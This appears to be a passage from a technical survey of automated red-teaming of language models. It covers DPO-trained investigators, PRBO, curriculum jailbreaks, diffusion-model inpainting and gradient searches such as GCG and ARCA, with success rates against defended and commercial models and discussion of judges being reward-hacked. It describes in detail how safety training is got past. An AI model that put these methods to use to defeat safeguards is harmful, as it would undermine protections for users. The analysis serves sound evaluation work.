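The most effective way to get a model to produce an exact string is often to ask it to repeat that string. Li and colleagues found that in some DPO runs, the investigator learned to write little besides such requests, a failure called mode collapse. One of their harmless targets was an encyclopedia passage about the red panda. The supervised investigator wrote the start of an article about a zoo's most popular animal. After DPO, the investigator wrote the passage nearly word for word, so that the target model would continue by repeating it.

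To get other strategies, they ran further rounds of DPO with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would have written. The reward in each round is:

log p(y|x) − λ × log q̄(x|y)

Here q̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ is β₁ − β₂. Suppose the first round writes the comedy scene 99% of the time and the baiting message 1% of the time. The comedy scene is 45 times as effective as the baiting message, but with λ at 0.5, the penalty cuts that advantage to about 4.5 times. A prompt that the first round never wrote would gain even more. After each round, the new investigator joins the average. Li and colleagues show that this amounts to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 that solves a hard optimisation problem as a series of simpler ones and averages the solutions.

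They tested the investigators on 4,096 continuations of real web text that the target model had written. The aim was to find any prompt at least as effective as the original, which Skapars and colleagues call weak inversion.

| Investigator | Average log-probability of the target | With the best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
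| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds mixed | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Log-probabilities closer to zero are better. DPO made the prompts more effective but halved their entropy. The later rounds restored the variety but made the prompts somewhat less effective. For the red panda passage, the round 2 prompt opened with a list of facts and measurements, and the round 3 prompt was a news report that led naturally into the passage.

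The mixture's entropy of 1.432 is exactly the mean of the figures for its four rounds, but a mixture of models that write different prompts should have more entropy than the mean. We therefore can't use this figure to judge whether the rounds differ. The rates at which each round's prompts repeat the target are better evidence, and they do differ. The mixture's best prompts also beat those of every single round, which suggests that different strategies work for different targets, provided that the mixture had no more attempts than each round did. High entropy can also come from disorder. Round 2 had the most entropy, but its prompts were less effective than the supervised investigator's and less fluent than round 1's.

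Finding several strategies is also easier than finding them in the right proportions. The mixture gives each round a quarter of the samples. If one round mostly produces requests for repetition and another mostly produces news reports, the two strategies get similar shares regardless of how often people use each. More rounds should in theory bring the mixture closer to q*, but Li and colleagues saw little gain after about four.

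### Harmful targets and the best of 25

For harmful targets, Li and colleagues drew their supervised pairs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then ran DPO on 5,000 harmful targets that a language model had written to imitate examples from AdvBench's test set, so the training targets were close to the test targets.

The test consists of 574 harmful strings that the target model must reproduce exactly and 50 harmful requests for which the investigator tries to elicit an agreeable opening phrase. For the requests, the researchers added a judge's score to the reward to check that the rest of the response was harmful. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each target, and the researchers kept the one with the highest probability of eliciting it.

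Against Llama-3.1 8B, the investigator succeeded on 98.8% of the strings and all 50 requests. With supervised training alone, it had succeeded on 2.6% of the strings and 42% of the requests. The gradient-based attack GCG had reached 57% and 56%, but against Llama 2 and on a different selection of targets. Li and colleagues warn that the automatic grader for the requests sometimes counts a harmless reply as a success.

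The near-perfect score on strings shows that the right prompt can make a model output almost any sentence. The prompts the paper prints from every round contain the string itself, so a developer learns that the model can be made to repeat a threat, but learns little about when it might threaten someone without being told to.

Keeping the best of 25 prompts also hides how well an investigator samples. An investigator that sampled the shop's posterior perfectly would write the comedy scene 77% of the time, so at least one of its 25 prompts would almost certainly be that scene, and the selection would return it. The results would look the same if the investigator's sampling had collapsed.

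The method takes little compute to run. In a separate test, a DPO investigator with only a billion parameters elicited all the harmful strings from Llama-3.1 8B and succeeded on 84% of the requests.

### Changing the training prompts

WildChat contains attacks that users wrote themselves, so the investigator might have learned its methods from them. To check, Li and colleagues trained a second investigator whose supervised pairs came from UltraChat, a dataset of machine-written conversations. They tried both investigators' attacks on models that neither had trained against. The table gives the share of the 50 harmful requests on which each investigator succeeded.

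| Model under attack | Trained on WildChat | Trained on UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (the training target) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B-Turbo | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack as system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack as user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 26% to 0%, or from 13 successes in 50 to none. Chance in which requests were chosen is unlikely to explain this drop, although a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce no successes in 50. The drop on GPT-4o from 16% to 8%, or from eight successes to four, could easily be chance.

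The comparison is good evidence that the supervised prompts still influence the investigator after DPO. The ideal distribution q* depends only on the target model's p(y|x) and p(x), so if DPO had brought both investigators to q*, they would have written the same kinds of prompts and transferred equally well. The difference is consistent with DPO keeping each investigator close to its own supervised starting point. Both investigators had a 100% success rate on the training target, so that measure could not reveal the difference.

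This result is much weaker evidence about which feature of WildChat mattered. The human-written attacks may have mattered, but the datasets also differed in size, with 110,163 pairs from WildChat and 1,049,476 from UltraChat. They differed in prompt length too, because the researchers kept WildChat prompts of 128 to 1,024 characters and UltraChat prompts of fewer than 100 tokens. Longer prompts may transfer better whoever wrote them. Removing only the attacks from WildChat and training again would separate these explanations.

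Training on WildChat also doesn't give an investigator the prior of real users. The length filter would have removed "Where is my parcel?", which has 19 characters. Li and colleagues also deleted near-duplicates, because a few users had sent large numbers of similar prompts. This stops those users from dominating the training, but it also discards the frequencies that p(x) is supposed to describe, since a prompt sent a thousand times counts about as much as one sent once.

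Transfer is different from realism, because a prompt that works on Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be one that no human tester would try, and a prompt that testers try every day may work only on Llama.

### Targets given as written descriptions

Li and colleagues use two stages when the target is a description, such as any response that repeats the myth that red makes bulls angry. First, a model writes responses that fit the description. Then an investigator writes prompts for each of those responses, as it would for any other string.

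To create the first-stage model's training data for hallucinations, the researchers collected the target model's responses to UltraChat prompts and had GPT-4o mini write a question about each response. A verifier, another copy of the target model, answered the question. The first-stage model learned to generate each response from its question and answer. DPO and Frank–Wolfe rounds then improved it, with the verifier's probability for the desired answer as the reward.

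Going through an intermediate response worked better than training on prompts directly. In a test on UltraChat, supervised training brought the verifier's score to −1.13, and DPO on that score alone left it unchanged. The two-stage method raised it to −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 for the prompts the descriptions came from.

The extra stage adds a condition for fair sampling. For a description d, the posterior over prompts is a sum over every response y that satisfies it:

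p(x|d) = Σ p(x|y) × p(y|d)

A perfect investigator supplies the first factor. The second factor is each response's share of all the qualifying responses that the target model gives in use. If the first-stage model wrote only theatrical insults, the investigator would trace them back to comedy scenes and miss the angry customers, even if it inverted every response perfectly. The first-stage reward favours responses that the verifier scores highly, so it tends to select clear-cut cases over borderline ones.

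Li and colleagues tried the method on 3,600 false claims from TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. At least one of 25 prompts elicited the claim in 85% of cases. They also tried 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour, which GPT-4o had extracted from the psychiatric manual DSM-5, and succeeded on 81%. Supervised training alone had reached 82% and 76%, so the later stages added much less here than for harmful strings. Pooling the prompts from three rounds, 75 for each false claim, raised the success rate on false claims to 93%.

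Some of these successes are doubtful evidence that the target model failed. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the target model continued the story. For the psychiatric descriptions, prompts printed in the paper ask the model to rewrite a passage from the point of view of someone who can't throw things away. A model that complies is doing a writing exercise, but the verifier cannot distinguish playing a character from having a disorder if the description mentions only what the response suggests about its speaker. Li and colleagues list this kind of exploitation of the judge, known as reward hacking, as a limitation of their work.

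### When almost every prompt fails

An investigator can learn from small increases in the log-probability of an exact string, but a judge scores every refusal zero, however close the prompt came to eliciting the behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, addressed this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). Its method, the propensity bound (PRBO), samples responses from a modified model that shows the behaviour readily, then corrects for the modification.

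The correction works by reweighting. Suppose the original shop chatbot answers the baiting message with an insult 2% of the time, and a modified copy does so 80% of the time, using the same insults in the same proportions. Each insult is then 40 times as likely from the copy, so counting each one as a fortieth gives 0.8/40 = 0.02, the original chatbot's rate. A few samples from the copy are enough to estimate it. PRBO uses a similar correction to put a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the original model shows the behaviour.

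3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a profile of the lab, reports that Transluce used PRBO to train investigators against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The summary of Schwettmann's (2025) talk on the lab's work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes investigators as learning distributions of situations that trigger failures. PRBO supplies the part of such a distribution that depends on the target model, but an estimate of how often the situations arise must come from another source.

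Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) address the same problem differently in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They fine-tune the target model so that it rarely refuses, and store the change to its weights separately. The smaller the fraction of this change they add to the original model, the harder the target. The investigator starts with the easiest target, which has the whole change added. Each time its average score passes a threshold, the researchers reduce the fraction by one step, until the investigator faces the original model.

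Their investigator was Qwen3.5-9B, and their targets were two newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They sought technical instructions that the developers had trained the targets to withhold, and chose cases where thousands of earlier attempts had failed. They trained a separate investigator for each behaviour, and the curriculum had a higher average success rate than PRBO or direct training in all twelve combinations of behaviour and target setting. On gpt-oss-120b, between 26% and 61% of single attempts succeeded. On Gemma, the averages ranged from below 1% to 50%, and some training runs produced no successful attacks. PRBO rarely succeeded, often because the investigator kept refusing to write attacks.

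The order reversed when one investigator trained on eight behaviours together. On 39 behaviours it had not trained on, PRBO succeeded in 60% of single attempts against Gemma, the curriculum in 44% and direct training in 7%. Against gpt-oss-120b the three methods were close, at 63%, 54% and 56% respectively. An easy behaviour may teach the investigator techniques that help with a hard one, which would explain why direct training improved so much. These rates come from single prompts with single responses, so they are a better measure than a best-of-25 score of what the investigator usually writes.

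They still don't make its prompts a sample from the posterior. Burzyński and colleagues maximise the judge's average score s(x) and penalise departures from the initial investigator. The standard solution to that problem is:

q(x) ∝ q₀(x) × exp(s(x)/β)

Here q₀ is the distribution of prompts Qwen3.5-9B writes when asked for an attack, before any training, so the prior reflects one model's habits. The exponential also weights prompts differently from Bayes' rule. If s were the elicitation probability and β were 1, the comedy scene would gain a factor of 2.4 over the baiting message, instead of the 45 it gains under Bayes' rule. With a small β, the factor could be in the thousands. Training can reach the posterior only if it rewards the *logarithm* of the elicitation probability, as Li and colleagues do.

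Transluce's *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Transluce used two search methods, one that examines the model's internals and evolves prompts towards a behaviour, and another that generates and tests prompts in large numbers. Many of the prompts read like ordinary messages. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sometimes replied in Russian to a question asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat.

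Chowdhury and colleagues had the same judging problem as the earlier investigators. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited this error. They had people label the search's transcripts, then revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the labels. They then sampled many new responses to the prompts in each pattern. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. These rates estimate p(y|x) but not p(x).

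## Filling in the prompt with a diffusion language model

The inverse models and investigators described so far needed extra training to turn an output into a prompt. A diffusion language model can do this without it, because it is trained from the start to fill gaps anywhere in a text. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts only four published papers that use diffusion models to attack language models. Most of the evidence below comes from one research group in Munich.

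### Filling gaps in any order

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text z they picked a random number t between 0 and 1 and replaced each token with a blank, called a mask, with probability t. The model had to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Its training error is:

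L = −E[ (1/t) × Σ log p(zᵢ | z_t) ]

Here z_t is the partly masked text, and the sum runs over the masked positions. Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from dominating the total. On average, this error is at least as large as the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text, so reducing it tends to make real text more probable under the model.

To write something new, the model starts with only blanks and predicts them all at once. It keeps some of its predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts those again, until no blanks remain.

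During training, the visible tokens sometimes come mostly from the start of a text and sometimes mostly from the end, so the model learns to predict an answer from a prompt and a prompt from an answer. It thus learns the joint distribution p(x, y) over prompts x and answers y, which determines both p(y|x) and the posterior over prompts, p(x|y).

Nie and colleagues tested how well LLaDA learns both directions. They gave models lines from famous Chinese poems and asked for the next or previous line, using 496 pairs of lines. LLaDA scored 48.8 forwards and 42.4 backwards, while GPT-4o scored 82.7 and 34.3. LLaDA's scores are more even mainly because it is much weaker forwards. It beat the small model Qwen2.5 7B by only about four points when asked for the previous line.

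*DiffER* (2026) examines whether diffusion models avoid the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't get from B back to A. In its pilot experiments, accuracy reached 92% at baseline but fell on reversed questions when the training data favoured one direction. Avoiding the reversal curse therefore depends on the training data as well as the model's design. If developers filter harmful text out of that data, the model may also be worse at predicting what comes before such text.

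### Holding the response fixed

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues use this ability in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, published in November 2025 and later revised. They place 64 blanks in front of a target response and have the diffusion model fill them in. They call this inpainting, the image-editing term for filling in a missing part of a picture.

In the revised version, the model fills the blanks over 64 steps, starting with those it is most confident about. Before each step, the researchers also hide a random part of the response. The model learned from texts with gaps throughout, so a response that always stayed complete would be unlike anything in its training. They found that hiding parts of the response raised the success rate.

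They then send the finished prompts to each target model. The diffusion model never trains against the target and receives no feedback from it. In a variant, Lüdke and colleagues added feedback by having the diffusion model propose several candidates at each step and keeping the one that made the response most probable under the target. They reported in the first version of the paper that this helped. In the revised version, they counted the extra queries to the target and found that using them to test additional ordinary samples worked at least as well.

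The version of LLaDA fine-tuned to answer questions was poor at generating prompts. Nie and colleagues hid tokens only in the responses during fine-tuning, so the model was not trained to fill in prompts at that stage. Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately suppress a model's ability to generate prompts from harmful responses before releasing it.

The prompts are not exact samples, even from the diffusion model's own version of the posterior. Nie and colleagues explain that, in principle, the model should choose at random which predictions to blank out again. Inpainting instead keeps the most confident ones and always takes the most likely token for each blank, which favours common wording. The variation between attempts appears to come only from the random hiding of the response. Lüdke and colleagues report that a more random procedure had a similar success rate,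 but that doesn't show whether it produced the same kinds of prompts.

### Why a few samples might be enough

Suppose each sampled prompt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that all N samples fail is (1 − a)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − a)^N

If one prompt in twenty works, 60 samples have a 95% chance of including a success. But *a* depends on the target model, and the diffusion model was trained without it. Lüdke and colleagues therefore estimate *a* through a third distribution, *q*, which describes the human-written text that both models were trained on.

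Let S(τ) be the set of prompts whose average harm score under q is at least τ. The argument rests on the overlap between this set and q(x|y), the distribution of texts that precede the target response. Two assumptions connect the overlap to the actual models:

- *Surrogate fidelity*: the diffusion model's p(x|y) is within ε₁ of q(x|y).
- *Target fidelity*: the target model's p(y|x) is within ε₂ of q(y|x), for every prompt x.

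Both distances are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With harm scores between 0 and 1, the assumptions imply:

a ≥ q(S(τ + ε₂) | y) − ε₁

A prompt whose average score under q is at least τ + ε₂ has an average score of at least τ on the target, because the two averages differ by at most ε₂. The diffusion model's share of such prompts is at most ε₁ below their share under q.

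For example, suppose that human text had the same proportions as the shop example, and that a prompt succeeds if it elicits an insult with probability at least 0.5. Only the comedy scene meets this threshold, with a probability of 0.9, and it makes up 77% of the posterior. If ε₁ is 0.2 and ε₂ is 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.8, the comedy scene still meets it, and a is at least 0.57. Three samples then have at least a 92% chance of including a success. But if ε₂ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 1 and no prompt meets it, so the argument gives no guarantee.

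Safety training, however, is meant to make ε₂ large. In ordinary text, an answer often follows a dangerous question, but a safety-trained model refuses to answer. For that question, the distance between the two distributions may be close to 1. Target fidelity has to hold for every prompt, so one such question is enough to make the guarantee uninformative.

To answer this, Lüdke and colleagues gave a Llama model the partly written prompts from successive steps and found that its responses became steadily more harmful as the diffusion model filled in the blanks. They conclude that the gap between the models is small in practice. However, their graph covers attacks that succeeded, which we would expect to become more harmful as they neared completion. The measurement shows that some prompts also work on the target. This is a much weaker property than target fidelity, but it is all the attack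 needs, so inpainting can work well even where the theorem does not apply.

### Results on six open models

The revised paper tests 2,000 generated prompts for each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. The judge, a fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT, scores each response from 0 to 1. A request counts as a success if *any* of its responses scores above 0.5, so the success rates below are shares of requests.

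Three of the six targets are versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defences. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. Circuit Breakers redirects the model's internal representations of harmful content towards refusal. MixAT trains the model against a mixture of text attacks and small numerical changes to its input.

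The table compares inpainting across three diffusion models. The paper's main results use LLaDA-MoE. Best-of-N, the strongest competing method, makes 2,000 copies of each request with random misspellings, scrambled letters and changed capitalization.

| Target model | LLaDA-MoE | LLaDA 8B | Dream | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
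| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 100% | 98% | 39% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 98% | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 88% | 80% | 5% | 2% |

LLaDA-MoE was trained on 20 trillion tokens, LLaDA 8B on 2.3 trillion and Dream on 580 billion. Their order fits the idea that a better model of human text makes a better attacker, but the three also differ in design.

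Fluent rewording alone doesn't explain the results. When an uncensored Llama 3 paraphrased each request 2,000 times, the success rate was 59% against LAT, 41% against Circuit Breakers and 20% against MixAT. Against GPT-5, a commercial model from August 2025, inpainting with 100 prompts per request succeeded on 53% of requests, compared with 13% for Best-of-N.

With 2,000 tries per request, though, even the 88% against MixAT could come from prompts that work only about once in 1,000 times.

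Judging errors also build up over so many tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check responses that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. For Best-of-N, one flagged response was weak evidence that the target had failed, so the paper recommends collecting several for each request. The paper did not test inpainting. False alarms probably can't explain the whole result, because Best-of-N had as many chances to trigger them against MixAT but succeeded on only two requests. Still, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, inpainting's success rate fell from 88% to 45% against MixAT, from 98% to 82% against LAT and from 100% to 91% against Circuit Breakers.

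### Finding one success and missing another kind

Even a perfect judge would leave the question of coverage open. Suppose two separate kinds of prompt succeed. The diffusion model writes one kind with probability 0.10 and the other with probability 0.001, and everything else it writes fails. With 50 samples:

- the chance of finding at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.101)⁵⁰ = 99.5%
- the chance of finding the rarer kind is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ = 4.9%

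The attack would almost certainly count as a success but reveal only one of the two faults to the developer. Finding the common kind with 95% probability takes 29 samples, and finding the rare kind takes about 3,000. Human testers may even try the rare kind most, since these probabilities only measure how often the diffusion model generates each kind.

The fidelity assumptions don't solve this problem. If ε₁ is 0.05, a kind of failure with probability 0.10 under q must have a probability of at least 0.05 under the diffusion model. But a kind with probability 0.001 under q could have a probability of zero, and then no number of samples would find it. An approximation that is good overall can therefore leave out every rare kind of failure. The success rate doesn't measure how many are missing, so that number has to be estimated separately.

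An experiment on repairing models gives some evidence that inpainting misses failures. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and kept the 16 most effective for each. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse these prompts. They also tried continuous adversarial training, first on a fixed set of requests and then on LLaDA's prompts. This method makes small numerical changes to the model's input during training. The table gives the share of 100 test requests on which each attack succeeded.

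| Attack | No extra training | Diffusion prompts only | Continuous training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 98% | 23% | 88% | 32% |
| Best-of-N | 99% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 39% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Any of five attacks | 100% | 88% | 88% | 36% |

Training on the diffusion model's prompts protected the target well against more prompts from the same source but did little against Best-of-N. Continuous training alone protected it well against Best-of-N but did little against the diffusion model's prompts. A developer who tested only with the diffusion model's prompts would therefore have overestimated how well training on them worked. This is indirect evidence about coverage, because training can fail to fix a fault even when the training examples include it. Best-of-N's scrambled text is also unrepresentative of what human testers write.

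### What diversity and perplexity leave out

Lüdke and colleagues compared the meanings of pairs of prompts using cosine similarity, and report that inpainting's prompts were more varied than those of any other attack they tested. Hu and colleagues used the same measure and found an average similarity of 0.178 between inpainting's prompts, lower than for GCG or Best-of-N.

An average over pairs barely changes when a rare kind of prompt is included. In the example above, the rarer kind makes up about 1% of the successful prompts. Suppose two prompts of the same kind have a similarity of 0.2 and two of different kinds have a similarity of zero. The average over the successful prompts is then 0.196 with the rare kind and 0.200 without it. The measure also responds to subject matter, so comedy scenes set in a shop, a bank and a hospital would look varied even though they exploit the same fault.

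The prompts' perplexity under the target model was about as low as that of ordinary UltraChat requests and JailbreakBench's original harmful requests. A filter that blocks improbable text would therefore miss many of the prompts, which is an advantage over GCG's scrambled strings.

But probable text isn't always something a tester would type. Of the three prompts the paper prints, one reads like a writing exercise that gives its scenario twice, one like a news item followed by a question, and one like a list of questions and answers. All three could come from a web page. Repetition also lowers perplexity, because repeated sentences are easy for a model to predict.

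## The case for searching for the worst input

A prompt can do harm even if no tester would have thought of it, because one person can find it by any method and post it for others to paste. On the search view, a developer should therefore look for the prompt most likely to elicit the target output, however unlikely anyone was to type it.

### Why one working input may be enough

Suppose a customer of the shop posts the comedy scene online, and its share of traffic rises from 1% to 20%. The chance of an insult rises from about 1% to about 18%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The prior can change in a day, but a prompt's elicitation probability stays the same until the developer changes the model. The developer can also measure that probability without knowing anything about users.

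Knowing the highest elicitation probability of any prompt would even make the choice of prior unnecessary. Call it m. For every prior p(x):

Σ p(y|x) × p(x) ≤ m

The left side is an average of elicitation probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the owner knew that no prompt elicits an insult more than once in a million responses, they would know that the failure rate is at most one in a million for customers and testers alike, whether or not the test prompts were a fair sample.

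Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, give another reason to search for the worst input. Many models in use choose the most likely token at every step, or sample in a way that favours likely ones. A response with a modest probability can then appear nearly every time, so ordinary sampling would understate the risk.

However, a search can only give a lower bound on m, because a stronger prompt than the best one it finds may exist. Jones and colleagues say they leave some problems unsolved, including how to certify that a model lacks a failure.

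### How to search through text

Optimisers usually make many small adjustments, which isn't possible with words. But a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows which small change to those numbers would raise the objective. The changed numbers seldom match any real token, so each method needs a way to use the gradient to choose real tokens.

The method of Jones and colleagues, called ARCA, searches for a prompt x and an output o together. An auditing objective φ(x, o) scores how well the pair shows the behaviour of interest, such as a harmless prompt that leads to a toxic output. ARCA maximises:

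φ(x, o) + λ × log p(o|x)

The second term, weighted by λ, rewards pairs in which the model is likely to produce o after x. If p(o|x) is above 0.5, each token in o also has a probability above 0.5, so a model that always picks the most likely token will produce o.

ARCA changes one token at a time, a procedure called coordinate ascent. Testing every candidate for one position would take about 50,000 runs of GPT-2, so ARCA first ranks the candidates using less compute. For a position in the output, a single run gives the exact probability of every candidate given the preceding tokens. Gradients estimate how each candidate would affect φ and the tokens that follow. ARCA averages gradients at several random tokens, which probably makes the estimate more reliable. It then computes the exact objective for the top few candidates, keeps the best one and moves to the next position.

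In one test on the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, the researchers chose toxic comments of one to three tokens as target outputs and searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would produce them. A prompt could not share any token with its target comment, which ruled out requests to repeat it. Every method failed on most three-token comments. Some comments may be impossible to elicit, so the researchers also calculated success rates using only those for which at least one search had found a prompt. ARCA succeeded on 58% of these, and an earlier method, AutoPrompt, on 29%. Nobody knows how many of the excluded comments have a prompt that every search missed.

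Ordinary users could run into some of the errors ARCA found. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, a senator for Texas. But many prompts were gibberish until the researchers added a term for fluency and held the opening words fixed. ARCA also needs gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights, though its prompts sometimes work on models whose weights are private. Of 100 prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic comments, 20 also led GPT-3 to produce toxic text.

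*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) uses a safety classifier to identify bad outputs. The prompt starts as six positions, with every token equally likely at each. The Gumbel softmax, an approximation to sampling, turns these probabilities into blends of tokens. The target model takes the blends as input, and its response, also blended, goes to the classifier. The method then uses the gradient of the classifier's score, computed back through both models, to shift the probabilities towards prompts that produce less safe responses. The final prompt uses the most likely token at each position. This method requires access to the internals of both the classifier and the target model.

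They ran it against a two-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA and collected 200 prompts from each method. A larger classifier that wasn't used in the search then scored the responses. Based on those scores, 33% of the basic method's prompts were unique and successful. Adding a penalty for improbable text raised this to 86%. The figure was 11% for reinforcement learning and 3% for crowdworkers' prompts from BAD.

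Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, looks for text to add to a harmful request that makes the target most likely to begin its response by agreeing. It uses gradients to pick possible replacement tokens, tests a batch of them, and keeps the one that works best. This again requires the target's weights. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) notes that strings found on open models also had some success against commercial ones. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites later tests in which GCG's strings did not transfer, so an attacker can't count on transfer.

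The original GCG success rates also depend on a crude rule for judging responses. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gives the rule, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of 29 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The rule would count a nonsensical response as a success and a harmful response containing the word "illegal" as a failure.

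### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A judge can give a response a high score because it is harmful or because the judge is wrong, and a search for high scores selects for both. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. Random sampling would turn up such a response about once in a thousand prompts, but a search that scores many thousands of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones could return almost nothing but these errors.

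This effect can be large. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the classifier that guided the search rated 71% of the basic method's prompts as successful. The independent classifier rated 33% as successful, and only 12% when it was given the response without the prompt. The search had partly learned to write prompts that looked unsafe themselves.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a response from Llama 2 explaining that cats can't be friends with humans. The judge gave it a 99% probability of being toxic. None of the paper's human participants could elicit a response that the judge scored above 50%, which the paper treats as a strength of automated search. But if many of the search's successes resemble the cat response, the comparison partly measures how well each method produces false positives.

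A better judge can change what a search finds. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. With a judge trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the attacker learned to write toxic nonsense, which the judge reliably classified as false. The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, and trained a new judge on those labels. With the new judge, the attacker's prompts turned to American politics, and GPT-3's responses touched on common subjects of misinformation.

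### Unreadable prompts and the likelihood penalty

Beutel and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks useful for learning the limits of a model's robustness, but unlike anything real users would send, even hostile ones. An attacker can paste a scrambled string without understanding it, at least until the developer adds a filter for improbable text, so this objection is weak for deliberate attacks. It is strong for accidental failures, because no customer will type such a string by chance, and it therefore adds almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use.

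One reply is to make likelihood part of the objective. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, borrow a technique called adaptive stress testing from work on self-driving cars and robots, where engineers look for the *likely* ways in which a system could fail. For a prompt x and a response o, their attacker's reward is:

α × u(o) + ζ × u(x, o) + γ × log p(x) / length(x)

Here u is a safety model's estimate that the text is unsafe. The second term catches exchanges whose two halves are harmless separately but harmful together. The third is the average log-probability per token that the target model gives to the prompt, weighted by γ.

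One study trained an attacker model to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that led base models, which have had no safety training, to write something unsafe. Against Llama-3.1 8B, it reports a success rate 5.1 times as high as earlier methods reached, with prompts 2.1 times as likely under the target model. Rewarding only unsafe responses made the prompts less likely. Because base models learn from text similar to Reddit posts, the target's probabilities are a reasonable guide to what someone might post next on Reddit, but a worse guide to what people ask a chatbot.

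Hardy and colleagues accept that a search that ignores likelihood may be useful for finding the worst attacks on a finished chatbot. They want likely prompts to train base models and to test filters that block improbable text.

Adding a likelihood term changes which prompt scores highest, but the search still looks for a single prompt. If the objective is log p(y|x) + log p(x), that prompt is the most probable one under the posterior. In the shop example this is the comedy scene, whose product of prior and elicitation probability is 0.0090. If the scene made up only 0.1% of traffic, its product would be 0.0009, and the baiting message would score highest with 0.0018. The search would then never return the comedy scene, even though it works 90% of the time.

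### Collapse and the diversity reward

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow what an attacker model writes, as DPO did with requests for repetition. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, to train an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The attacker's 1,024 prompts were almost identical, and 98% of them succeeded. On ten other models, the success rate was 91% for one and 0% for the other nine. Because the prompts varied so little, this was close to testing a single prompt on ten models.

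A collapsed search also doesn't always settle on a strong prompt. In an experiment on GPT-2, Casper and colleagues removed the part of the reward that encouraged variety. The attacker then wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew a toxic response. When the reward included the variety term, 31% of the attacker's prompts drew one.

Collapse is a problem even for a developer who worries only about deliberate attacks, because attackers can repeat a weak prompt, such as the baiting message, until it works. Since an attacker needs only one working prompt, the developer has to fix all of them, including many that are far weaker than the best. The argument that one failure is enough therefore makes coverage more important, and a search that returns one prompt helps fix only that one.

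Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried to prevent collapse by rewarding variety directly. They first had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own test for success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. The reward for each attempt multiplies up to four scores:

R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × shortness

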